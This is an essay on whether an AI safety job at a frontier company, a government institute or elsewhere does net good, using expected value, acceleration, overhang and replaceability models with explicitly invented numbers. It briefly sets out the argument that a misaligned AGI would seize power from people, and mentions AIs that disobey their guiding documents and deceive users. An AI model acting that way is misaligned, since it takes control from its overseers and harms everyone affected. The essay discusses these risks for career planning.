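# Choosing a career in AI safety when your work might do net harm

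## What it means not to know whether your work helps or harms

Careers in AI safety involve research, engineering, policy or support work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. Some of these jobs could also increase the risk they are meant to reduce, and the people who take them often cannot tell in advance which effect will be larger.

A software engineer who worries about AI might have two job offers. One is from the safety team at a frontier AI company, meaning a company that develops the most capable general AI models. She would build tests that catch a model deceiving its users. These tests might prevent a disaster, but they might also make the company's products easier to trust and sell, attract investment, and so bring forward the date when somebody builds a very powerful AI that nobody knows how to control. People in the field call that last effect acceleration.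 The other offer is an ordinary programming job at an online retailer, which would make no difference to AI.

Her worry about AI rests on an argument that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) set out in *Misalignment or misuse?*. Suppose developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outdoes humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work, and its goals differ from the ones they intended. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI with almost any unintended goal would have a reason to take control away from people, and a capable enough one could do it. Sharadin, a critic they discuss, replies that extreme power generally serves a goal no better than moderate power. They answer that some goals have no limit in time or space, and for those more power keeps helping. They claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take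 extensive empirical evidence. Many insiders also take the danger seriously. The think tank IFP counts over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies who in July 2026 called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research.

### Safety work and capabilities work

The engineer's job is harder to classify in practice than on paper. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, defines capability research as training stronger models and testing better methods, and safety research as making those models less likely to cause harm. Capability research is more commonly called capabilities work, meaning work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. But Gan also notes that the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. For example, a method that gets a model to follow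 instructions reliably makes it both less dangerous and more useful.

The label "safety" is an unreliable guide to whether work helps or harms, because people have incentives to use it. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes work that passes as safety research because a safety team released it, companies that present capability gains as safety progress, and researchers who frame their proposals to suit safety-minded grantmakers.

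A rising safety score is weak evidence that a project made anything safer. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024–25. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. When they scored models by accuracy averaged over both kinds of record, the scores followed general knowledge closely (a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad exam). When they scored only how often a model correctly labeled safe records, the correlation fell to 0.16. So whether a safety score mostly reflects general capability can depend on the scoring formula. On the benchmark's own headline metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. The correlations come from just 20 models, and they don't show that safety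 research makes models more capable.

Speeding up AI development also makes safety work harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the AI systems at each level for safety work before the next level arrives. A safety team could do good research and still leave safety further behind AI capabilities if its presence helped the company move faster.

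Safety work can also backfire without making any model more capable. Much of it aims at alignment, which in the narrow technical sense means getting an AI to try to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that a would-be dictator needs this too, since nobody can carry out a plan with an AGI that ignores orders. They think some approaches would in principle not raise the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques plausibly do. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods, but it rejects a halt to alignment research. It argues that without safeguards, criminals could use AI models much more easily, and misaligned systems acting with little oversight could do serious damage themselves.

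### Expected value, counterfactuals and three kinds of uncertainty

The engineer can compare her two offers by their expected value and their counterfactual effect. The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened if she had taken her next option. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates counterfactual effect with a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian. The student is visibly helping, but the counterfactual effect is harmful because a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance now doesn't, and the patient gets a beginner instead of a doctor.

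Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether the overall effect of an action is positive or negative. This differs from not knowing how large the effect is. A doctor may not know whether a vaccination drive will save ten lives or a thousand and still be quite sure that it should go ahead.

People say "I don't know if my work is good or bad" about at least three different situations. We can score the safety job in points above or below the retail job, which we set at zero.

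In the first situation, the expected value is positive, but there is a small chance of serious harm. The engineer gives the job an 80 percent chance of doing 10 points of good, a 15 percent chance of changing nothing and a 5 percent chance of doing 60 points of harm. The expected value is 8 − 3 = +5. The harm would have to reach 160 points before the expected value fell to zero, so her estimates could be off by a fair amount and it would still be positive.

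In the second, the expected value is near zero. She sees a 51 percent chance of doing 100 points of good and a 49 percent chance of doing 100 points of harm, which gives 51 − 49 = +2. A small change in these estimates could make the result negative. With a chance $p$ of a gain $G$ and otherwise a loss $H$, the expected value is $pG-(1-p)H$, which is positive only if $p/(1-p)$ exceeds $H/G$. At 51/49, $p/(1-p)$ is about 1.04, so if the possible harm is just 5 percent larger than the possible good, the job has a negative expected value even though it will *probably* help. But +2 is small only relative to the stakes, and if 100 points represent a million lives, it represents 20,000 lives.

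In the third situation there is no defensible average. The engineer finds respectable arguments that the job has a 30 percent chance of helping, and equally respectable ones for 70 percent, and nothing she knows favours any figure in that range over another. With 100 points at stake each way, the expected value lies somewhere between −40 and +40. Splitting the difference at zero would mean claiming to know something she doesn't. Philosophers model this with imprecise credences, which are sets of probabilities in place of single ones. The problem differs from the second situation in how it responds to a small, certain benefit. Suppose the safety job pays better and she would give the extra money to charity, adding a certain 5 points. The second estimate rises from +2 to +7. The third now runs from −35 to +45, and she is no closer to a decision.

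These kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that the expected value of such work is uncertain enough that people should spread their efforts over several causes. A commenter objected that the essay kept switching between a probability barely above one half and no determinate probability, and that only the first could support its advice. Someone with no idea whether a cause is good has no more reason to back it than to back its opposite. The author conceded the inconsistency and said the second description was closer to the truth.

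### Why the sign matters more here than in most careers

Someone choosing between nursing and teaching may misjudge which does more good, but the loss is only the difference between two benefits. An engineer considering an AI safety job could instead work in retail, which is roughly harmless. If the safety job does net harm, the retail job would have been the better choice.

The harm she could do is also less limited than usual. 80,000 Hours remark that a novelist who fails to find a publisher has, at worst, wasted some time. They expect accidental harm to be concentrated in fields that lack an established reputation, clear feedback or expert consensus, and in fields where groups have conflicting interests. They consider global health relatively safe by these standards, and AI policy and strategy perhaps the riskiest area they recommend.

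Multiplying every outcome in the examples by a thousand would not turn any benefit into a harm or any harm into a benefit, but it would make each mistake a thousand times worse. That includes the mistake of turning down a job that would have helped, so high stakes alone are not a reason to stay out of AI safety.

### The 51/49 remark

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 essay that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, opens with the statement that Holden Karnofsky "thinks there's a 49% chance his actions are making things worse". Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic, a frontier AI company, in 2025. The statement comes from a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, but what Karnofsky said there is a little different.

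The numbers came from the host, Rob Wiblin, who asked whether someone on a well-defined AI project could be at least 60 percent confident that it was beneficial, against 40 percent for "neutral or harmful", or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Karnofsky replied, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49", and said that the more considerations one takes into account, the closer the figure gets to "50+ε%", or barely above even. So the essay's version leaves the neutral outcomes out of the 49 and attributes to Karnofsky a figure he thought too optimistic.

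Karnofsky's reasons for the 51/49 estimate were partly about how safety work can go wrong. Alignment research might draw people away from an approach that would have worked, give them a false sense of security, or help some group of humans seize power. In global health nearly everyone wants fewer children to die, whereas in AI some coalition is working against whatever you are trying to do. But the bigger reason was that Karnofsky was judging actions by their effect on the next several billion years, and said that malaria bed nets would also come out very close to 50/50 on that test. Wiblin thought 60/40 was fair for some technical work when judged in hindsight 20 to 50 years later, and Karnofsky largely agreed that a smaller scope makes such odds more reasonable.

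Wiblin also asked how the odds could be so poor if doubling all the work on AI risk seems clearly good. Karnofsky saw no conflict, because noise shrinks as the sample grows. For example, if 10,000 independent projects each have a 51 percent chance of adding one point and a 49 percent chance of removing one, the total is positive about 98 percent of the time. But safety projects are not fully independent, because they share theories, funders and employers. If one shared assumption is wrong, many of them will fail in the same direction.

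All of this is Karnofsky's impression, not a measurement. He is experienced, but he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage to one of its co-founders. A near-even figure for everybody's work also makes work at an AI company look less exceptional. Still, he thinks the average is positive, and calls AI safety "a great cause to work in".

The essay says that Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk for similar reasons, but his position differs from Karnofsky's more than that suggests. The centre works on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce them. Cluelessness means having no adequate basis for judging which of two options has the better total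 consequences. This is the third situation, whereas Karnofsky's is the second. Accordingly, Karnofsky took a job in AI, while Clifton moved partly into funding work on animal welfare, though he was not confident that this work avoids the same problem. The centre's other conceptual researchers came to a similar view to Clifton's. Its board and the rest of its staff did not, and the new leaders, while granting that prediction is hard, remained convinced that the work should go on.

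### Paralysis and recklessness

A person who takes all this seriously can fail in two opposite ways, and any procedure for choosing has to avoid both.

Paralysis means rejecting every option that could do harm, and it comes from sensible advice. 80,000 Hours recommends dropping any option that might have a big negative impact and choosing the most promising of the rest. But it admits that a reader may find that most options carry that risk, and that the options with the most upside often have the biggest downsides. Karnofsky thinks that almost anything one does in AI could have unintended bad effects. If that is right, a strict filter leaves the engineer little or no safety work. It rules out even the first job above, which has an average value of +5, because of a 5 percent chance of a bad outcome.

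Recklessness is treating a good intention or a favourable guess as enough. Dalton and Vollmer, discussing how to avoid accidental harm, cite Scared Straight, a well-intentioned programme to reduce crime that researchers found had increased it. Favourable guesses go wrong more systematically. 80,000 Hours explain that the option someone ranks first has probably got there partly through an error in its favour, so it is likely to be worse than it looks. Effort can make this worse. *A simple argument for trying less hard* holds that people who push themselves very hard become more prone to motivated reasoning about their work and have less slack to notice that it is doing harm.

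The engineer would be paralysed if she refused the first job because of its small chance of a very bad outcome, and reckless if she took the second without asking whether the possible harm was 5 percent bigger than the possible good. In the third situation, she can't use the average outcome to defend either choice. "It might do harm" and "I mean well" are no better reasons here than in the first two.

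## Estimating the effect of taking one job

Suppose the engineer gets a third offer, from a government institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. To compare it with the other two, she has to estimate what each would change. A job can affect the risk of catastrophe through the work itself, acceleration, her influence on the employer, the career capital she gains (skills, contacts, credentials and character that affect what she can do later) and the signal she sends by joining. Any of these can raise or lower that risk.

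### How a job changes the risk

The main reason to take a safety job is to reduce risk directly. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the examples of alignment research, policies for releasing models safely, and security work to prevent model theft. 80,000 Hours thinks a person in one of these roles can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it, and that access to stronger models and more computing power often improves the work.

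The effect is close to zero if she fixes a part of the problem that was never going to cause the disaster. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, raises this objection to his own new job, which is to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. Most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey such documents, in which case a better document wouldn't help much. Carlsmith gives the objection some weight but took the job. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of 11 experts' views on jobs that advance AI capabilities, points out that a fix can also do harm, by hiding evidence of later problems or by leading a company to release a model it would otherwise have thought too risky.

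How much she accelerates AI depends on what she works on. 80,000 Hours thinks that building larger models accelerates AI most, and that fine-tuning and applications contribute less, although good products attract investment. Another of the anonymous experts worries most about work that makes large models cheaper to train, especially when the researchers publish it.

A useful starting assumption, from Carlsmith, is that a new employee mostly strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. If that is harmful, her effect is harmful too, unless her own work does enough to counteract it. Few junior employees can change a company's direction. One anonymous expert would recommend taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job is very senior. 80,000 Hours treats influence over the company as a bonus, and warns that someone who argues badly for caution may convince colleagues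 that the case for it is weak.

Career capital helps only if she later uses it for something good. One expert in the 80,000 Hours collection thinks a junior employee's gain in skill probably does more good than her contribution to capabilities does harm, even on fairly pessimistic views about capabilities work. But another describes how someone can join a company to learn, make friends there, come to admire the technology and end up thinking that people exaggerate the risk, without ever meeting an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Skills that take five years to build are also of little use if very powerful AI arrives in two.

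The effect of the signal depends on whether the employer deserves the trust it gains. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had been the main beneficiary of AI researchers' worries about reckless employers, and that Jan Leike, who had helped lead safety work at OpenAI, had moved there. Moves like that reward caution if the company's reputation is accurate, but otherwise each safety-minded recruit makes the company look safer than it is. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by saying publicly that he sees a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future. Refusing a job also sends a signal, and one of the anonymous experts argues that conscientious people who do capabilities work weaken the message a general refusal would send.

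### A formula with invented numbers

A short formula can combine the first two pathways. Every number in it is invented. Let one unit be a one-in-a-billion change in the chance of catastrophe. Then

$$\text{net benefit} = s - d \times c$$

where $s$ is the direct risk reduction, $d$ is the number of days by which her work speeds up AI, and $c$ is the harm done by each of those days. For the company safety job, say that $s$ is between 1 and 6, with a central value of 3. Put $d$ between 0.2 and 1, with a central value of 0.5, and $c$ between −1 and 10, with a central value of 4. The central estimate is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = +1. The worst case is 1 − 1 × 10 = −9. The best is 6 − 1 × (−1) = +7, because if $c$ is negative, acceleration helps.

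Some people have tried to estimate $d$. Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF began as alignment research and later helped make chatbots useful. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano says he would "wildly guess" that he was among the 100 people who accelerated AI most in 2017–2020, though not the top 10, and that he brought powerful AI forward by a few days. An expert quoted by 80,000 Hours estimated that one more researcher adds about 1/6,000 to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021. If progress sped up in proportion, a year of that person's work would bring AI forward by about an hour and a half. By either estimate, half a day is probably high for an ordinary safety engineer.

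But a few effects are much larger than average. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that ChatGPT had attracted roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and that RLHF was the main reason for its success. Christiano doubted the claim about RLHF, but he was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised total investment by 2–5 percent, and guessed that such an increase could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. So the engineer should ask whether her project would remove an obstacle to a popular product, in which case $d$ could be far outside the range above.

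### Does acceleration do harm?

One of the anonymous experts uses the idea of serial work to explain why losing preparation time is harmful. Serial work consists of steps that have to be done one after another, so hiring more researchers doesn't speed it up. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has 5 years after AGI arrives before somebody uses it to destroy everything. Researchers can do half the work in those 5 years, so they have to do the other half beforehand, which takes 10 years. If AGI arrives after 9 years instead, they have done 45 percent of the work, need another 5.5 years, and run out of time six months before they finish.

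In this example, losing one day makes no difference unless the researchers would otherwise have finished just in time. But nobody knows the deadline, so each lost day has a small chance, $c$, of making them miss it.

The main reply is that slowing down now can create a hardware overhang, meaning unused computing power that makes later progress faster. If companies train smaller models than they could while chip factories keep running, they can advance quickly once they resume training larger ones. Gaining a day now would then mean losing part of a day later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that the later days are more useful for safety, because researchers have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like.

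This can go into the formula. Let $h$ be the harm of losing a day now, $r$ the share of that day that comes back later, and $v$ the value of a late day compared with a day now. Then

$$c = h(1 - rv)$$

Suppose $h = 10$ and $v = 2$. If none of the lost time comes back, $c$ is 10. If 30 percent comes back, $c$ is 4, the central value above. At 50 percent $c$ is zero, and at 55 percent it is −1, which means acceleration slightly reduces the risk. The whole invented range for $c$ therefore comes from disagreement about $r$, the share of lost time that comes back.

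AI Impacts describe two simple models. In one, a company that stops and restarts catches up with where it would have been without the stop ($r$ = 1). In the other, it carries on at its old speed from where it stopped ($r$ = 0). They expect the real value of $r$ to be between 0 and 1. They think a full catch-up is unrealistic because companies learn from each training run, and better models bring in money, staff and tools that speed up the next one.

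In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for similar jumps in the history of other technologies and found none. A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that AI may be different, because its bottleneck could be computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated that a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing after a three-year pause, and pointed to a gaming chip four times as good as its predecessor. That estimate looks too high, because the two chips came out about two years apart, and a fourfold gain every two years is an eightfold gain in three. The essay itself argues that overhang is a side effect of slowing down, and that people should presume a side effect is smaller than the main effect until somebody shows otherwise.

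Little hardware is also idle now. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes demand outrunning supply, with rents rising even for four-year-old chips. Albergotti's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) reported that frontier companies feared they had bought too little computing power. The shortage weakens the overhang argument but doesn't refute it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and companies could use new chips to serve customers during a pause in training, then move them to training when it resumes.

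The engineer has a better reason to discount the argument. It is mostly about pauses in training, and she isn't pausing anything. Turning down the job would delay an idea or a product improvement, not cause chips to pile up. The world will make up most of that delay if the idea is obvious, because somebody else will soon have it, but not if the idea is hard.

The argument also gets weaker as powerful AI gets closer, because any day lost is then one of the valuable late days. In the formula, $v$ falls to 1 and $c$ becomes $h(1-r)$, which is positive unless all the lost time is recovered. Christiano thought that speeding up AI progress by a week in 2018 did little harm, partly because so few people were working to reduce the risk that week, but many more are doing so now.

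Arguments from overhang also suit people who want to go fast anyway. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave overhang as a reason for speed in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which would make an overhang worse. 80,000 Hours makes the same observation but adds that it casts doubt on Altman's sincerity, not on the argument.

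Another reply is that some companies are more careful than others, and a faster careful company might keep a reckless one from developing advanced AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, so the argument also supports his own company. On this argument, $c$ is negative only if the engineer's employer is more careful than its rivals, is far enough ahead to delay without losing its lead, and actually uses the lead to reduce risk. The second condition looks doubtful, because in May 2026 Second Thoughts called the race between OpenAI and Anthropic "too close to call". On the third, Carlsmith, who thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, is wary of any story in which it does the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

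The two replies also weaken each other, so nobody can rely fully on both. If companies catch up quickly after a pause, a careful company can stop for a while without losing its place, and it has less need of a lead. If they don't catch up quickly, a lead is very valuable, but there isn't much overhang.

$c$ is probably positive for someone starting a job now. Even Amodei, who long defended competing while building carefully, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities have to advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. But there are also good reasons to put $c$ near zero. One of the anonymous experts says that if powerful AI comes sooner, fewer groups will be building it at the critical time, which might make the situation easier to handle.

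### What would happen if she said no

Both $s$ and $d$ have to be counterfactual effects, which depend on who would otherwise do the job (the question of replaceability). MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. Such jobs are competitive, so if she declines, the charity hires someone slightly less skilled who saves nine. By taking the job, she saves only one more life a week than her replacement would. MacAskill concludes that she would usually do more good by earning a high salary and giving most of it away, since the person who replaced her in a lucrative job would probably donate very little.

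Replaceability shrinks harm in the same way. MacAskill's Sophie could also become an engineer at a petrochemical company, where somebody else would do the work if she didn't. As long as she causes no more emissions than that person, nobody is worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. (Whether this excuses her morally is a separate matter.)

80,000 Hours used to make this argument too, and in their early years sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero. They withdrew that claim in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), and apologised for being slow to do so. Replaceability makes a person's real effect smaller than it looks, but the argument doesn't establish how much smaller, and half of a large harm is still large. The employer might not find anyone else at that salary, and whoever gets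 the offer was probably the best candidate, sometimes by a wide margin. 80,000 Hours add that high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies suggest a shortage of talent, so one more good applicant means more work gets done.

In the invented example, suppose the engineer would do 6 units of safety work at the company and speed up AI by one day. If she turned the job down, the company would have a 75 percent chance of hiring someone else, who would do two-thirds as much of both. Half of her work would therefore have happened anyway, since 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. That leaves $s$ = 3 and $d$ = 0.5, the central values above. If nobody would replace her, the job would score 6 − 1 × 4 = +2. With replaceability included, it scores 3 − 0.5 × 4 = +1. Replaceability halves both the benefit and the harm, so it can't turn a harmful job into a useful one.

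The sign changes only if she and the other candidate differ in what they are good at. Suppose the other candidate would do as much safety work, but she is a much stronger engineer and would speed up AI twice as much. Then $s$ is 6 − 0.75 × 6 = 1.5 and $d$ is 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, so the job's score is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. If the other candidate would instead speed up AI as much as she would but do only 2 units of safety work, the score is 4.5 − 0.25 × 4 = +3.5. So she should ask the hiring manager who else might take the job and what they would work on.

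The 80,000 Hours reply implies that the best candidate for a job is harder to replace. She therefore adds more good in a useful job, and more harm in a harmful one, than MacAskill's example suggests. The company hired her because it expected more from her than from the next candidate. She would do less harm than that candidate only if she held back on purpose or the company had misjudged her.

A full calculation would also include what the person she displaces does instead. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) criticises comparing her with only one replacement, because there is a chain of them. If the engineer takes the safety job, the runner-up may take another safety job, and that job's runner-up may take a third. If the last person in the chain would otherwise have worked outside the field, the field has gained a worker, and her effect is larger than the simple comparison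 shows. If she took a capabilities job, a similar chain would increase the harm in the same way.

Even if someone else would certainly do the same work, they might do it later. A critic told Christiano that RLHF research must have been either neutral, because others would have done it anyway, or harmful, because they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner is the main effect of most science and engineering, and that any harm from RLHF still has to be weighed against its benefits. Both points also apply to safety research that arrives a year early.

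### Break-even odds

When an estimate is this uncertain, it helps to work out how wrong it would have to be to change the answer. The net benefit is zero when $c = s/d$, which is 3/0.5 = 6 with the central values, so the engineer only needs to know whether $c$ is above or below 6. In terms of overhang, $c$ is 6 when 20 percent of the lost time comes back, so the company job is harmful if less than 20 percent does.

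Two people arguing on the forum LessWrong about safety jobs at AI companies worked out break-even odds of this kind. One said that the case against these jobs fails for anyone who gives the companies even a 20 percent chance of building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), and that raising that chance to 20.01 percent would be an incredible achievement for one person. The other asked what harm would come with that gain. Suppose nonprofit researchers would have an 80 percent chance of solving the problem, given enough time. The job then does net harm if it speeds up the company enough to lower their chance by more than 0.0025 percentage points, a quarter of the 0.01-point gain.

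That quarter is right if the two efforts are independent and one success is enough. The company's extra 0.01 points matter only if the nonprofits fail, which has a 20 percent chance, so they add 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. The nonprofits' loss of 0.0025 points cancels that gain, because it matters only in the 80 percent of cases where the company fails. If another year of work would raise the nonprofits' chance by 4 points, losing about five and a half hours of that year would lower it by 0.0025 points.

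The first person replied that one can construct such numbers but they aren't realistic. The two disagreed mostly about the companies. The second person thinks the companies' leaders only pretend to work on alignment and will obstruct research that threatens profits. The first pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first also expects a solution to look like ordinary machine-learning research, which these companies do well, and considers purely theoretical approaches hopeless. The second is less sure which research will work, but suspects people hold the first person's view because it lets them take well-paid jobs without guilt. The first had heard a similar suspicion about theorists, that they believe in theory because it lets them have pleasant nonprofit jobs.

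Neither of them estimated how much one safety researcher speeds up a company, though the answer depends on it. Company safety jobs may also make nonprofits' work more valuable, because a nonprofit's solution helps only if companies use it, and they may need safety staff who understand it. That would move the break-even point in favour of the company jobs.

The stakes in this exchange are far larger than in the invented example, where 0.01 percentage points would be 100,000 units. The example still works, because multiplying $s$ and $c$ by the same number doesn't change any signs, but the engineer can test her guesses against realistic stakes. Suppose she thinks a year of lost preparation raises the risk by one percentage point. Then each lost day does about 27,000 units of harm, and a job that speeds up AI by half a day has to cut the risk by about 1 in 73,000 to break even. If 3,000 safety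 workers together cut the risk by five points, the average worker cuts it by 1 in 60,000, which is barely enough, and the next recruit may well contribute less than the average.

### Comparing the three offers

So far the comparison has been with a job that makes no difference to AI. The engineer also has the institute's offer. It would give her less access to unreleased models, but she would do little to speed up AI. 80,000 Hours note that government bodies have trouble recruiting because they can't match company pay, so the institute may also find it harder to replace her. In the same invented units, the three offers look like this:

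| Offer | Lowest | Central | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety job at a frontier AI company | −9 | +1 | +7 |
| Government evaluation institute | −0.5 | +0.8 | +2 |
| Ordinary software job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company job has a positive effect as long as $c$ is below 6. But if she would otherwise go to the institute, the counterfactual effect of the company job is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, and it becomes negative once $c$ passes 4.4. If $c$ is between 4.4 and 6, the company job is better than doing nothing for AI safety but worse than the institute job, so checking only whether its effect is positive could lead her to choose the worse offer.

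The comparison is also much more sensitive to small errors. The central value of $c$ assumes that 30 percent of the lost time comes back. At 28 percent the two jobs are level, and nobody can estimate the effects of overhang to within two percentage points. The choice of central values within the ranges matters too. If $s$, $d$ and $c$ were independent and every value within their ranges were equally likely, the company job would average 3.5 − 0.6 × 4.5 = +0.8, the same as the institute's central estimate.

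The gap is small enough that pathways the formula leaves out could determine which job is better. A 2 percent chance that the company job leads to a senior post in which she does 10 units of good is worth 0.2 units, which equals the whole gap. A 2 percent chance that her colleagues talk her out of her concerns and she goes on to do 10 units of harm would subtract the same amount. The order in which she takes the jobs may also matter, since 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in an AI company.

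If the institute withdraws its offer, her next-best option becomes the ordinary software job. The counterfactual effect of taking the company job then rises from +0.2 to +1, although nothing about the company has changed.

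## Taking a job at a frontier AI company

The engineer's estimates for her two AI offers are so close that a small error could reverse their ranking. She can check her reasoning against that of people who have faced the same choice, including some who have worked at these companies for years. They disagree mostly about a few questions.

### Eleven experts on capabilities work

The anonymous advice cited earlier comes from a survey in which 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities. Eleven answered. 80,000 Hours chose people it considered well informed and knew to hold a range of views, so the answers don't show how common each view is. The answers are also old. One apparently treats GPT-4 as unreleased, which would date it to before March 2023.

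Three experts come close to telling readers to refuse such a job. One sees no plan for stopping AGI from destroying the world, and objects most to work whose effects spread beyond the company, whether by publishing methods, releasing models, or making AI look so profitable that more companies start building it. This expert advises readers to find an employer that stays behind the frontier and keeps its research closed. Another allows capabilities research only in a private team that could recognise an unsafe system and hold it back, but warns that if several teams believe they meet that standard, the most wrongly optimistic team decides what happens to everyone. The third calls it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI to have better models to study or to help a friendly company win.

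Five experts would accept such a job, with precautions. One recommends asking to join the safety team before assuming that the only options are pure capabilities work or no job at all. The same expert suggests spending some time at companies and some outside, because people who work at them tend to believe that alignment will be fairly easy. This expert also warns against senior fundraising and publicity jobs, which speed up AI a lot and teach few skills that a safety project could use. Another wants employees to spend at least 95 percent of their time doing the job well and the rest questioning what the company does, since criticism counts for more when it comes from a high performer.

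One expert in this group gives a more unusual answer, that the risk depends mostly on whether the first two to five companies to build very powerful AI can deal with each other in good faith, and less on how soon they build it. In this expert's view, a capabilities researcher who honestly convinced one company that a rival was 1 percent less likely to betray it would have done enough good to justify the job, while 0.1 percent might be too little. But if the same researcher had an idea that would bring AGI six months closer, it would probably be better not to tell the employer.

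The other three decide project by project. One thinks a complete solution to alignment will include methods that also make models more capable, so people who avoid all such methods leave part of the problem unsolved. Another says the label "capabilities" tells you little about whether a project is good. That expert asks whether a project removes an obstacle to AGI, whether it encourages others to spend more, whether it makes new safety research possible, and who will see the results. The same expert would avoid work on the obstacles to AGI, even if it would teach a lot, unless it clearly benefits alignment or has careful safeguards. Students needn't worry, because very few student projects matter much.

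Much of this depends on how much one person can speed up AI. The expert who counted one more researcher as 1/6,000 of the field was assuming an average contribution. The expert who used the words "extremely irresponsible" thinks that top researchers and engineers account for a large part of all progress. Both could be right, the first about most people in the field and the second about the top ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the best 60 people out of 6,000 do half the work. Each of them then contributes 1/120 of the total, so a year of their work brings AI forward by about three days, instead of the hour and a half for an average contributor. Everybody else contributes about 1/12,000, or half the average.

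They also disagree about how much losing a day matters. The experts who would refuse think alignment needs years of work that has to start now. One of those who would accept thinks losing time today matters little compared with having safety-minded people in good positions later. That view was easier to defend in early 2023 than at the end of 2026, when Amodei himself says that AI has been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. The advice to take a capabilities job for the skills has the same weakness, since it depends on having enough time left to use them.

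### The 80,000 Hours rule and its exceptions

80,000 Hours drew on this survey and two later ones for their review of jobs at frontier AI companies. They revised the review heavily in August 2024, explaining that the events of the previous year had made them more concerned about these companies. The version online in September 2026 was essentially unchanged, so their advice predates the resignations described below.

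Their rule of thumb is to avoid work "where a primary effect is to accelerate progress" towards AI that could transform the world, as long as nobody knows how to build it safely. The rule covers most jobs at these companies, including many outside research. People in sales, design, fundraising or human resources help the company succeed, and success generally lets it develop AI faster.

80,000 Hours make an exception for jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risk, such as alignment research and security, even at a company that does harm overall. They guess, for example, that protecting a powerful model from thieves is useful however irresponsible its owner is. Publicity work, by contrast, helps only if the company deserves the publicity. They extend the exception slightly to supporting jobs, such as an operations role that helps a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company.

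The other exception is much wider, and allows someone to take almost any job at a company whose leaders and structure they trust enough "to feel awesome" about its effect on the world. The argument is that a responsible company at the frontier can do things that nobody else can: test the most capable models for danger and warn people credibly, use early AI systems to defend against later ones, and set standards that rivals copy. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within a year. If a company does all this, helping it succeed is good, even through a job in sales.

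This exception applies only if the applicant judges the whole company favourably, and applicants have poor evidence for that judgment. 80,000 Hours point out that employees are mostly honest about their employer but work there because they believe in it. They suggest judging a company more by what it has spent or given up than by what it has announced. OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Several senior members left in 2024, reportedly in large part because the team never got that computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. A researcher who had joined because of the promise would have greatly overestimated the job's direct risk reduction, $s$.

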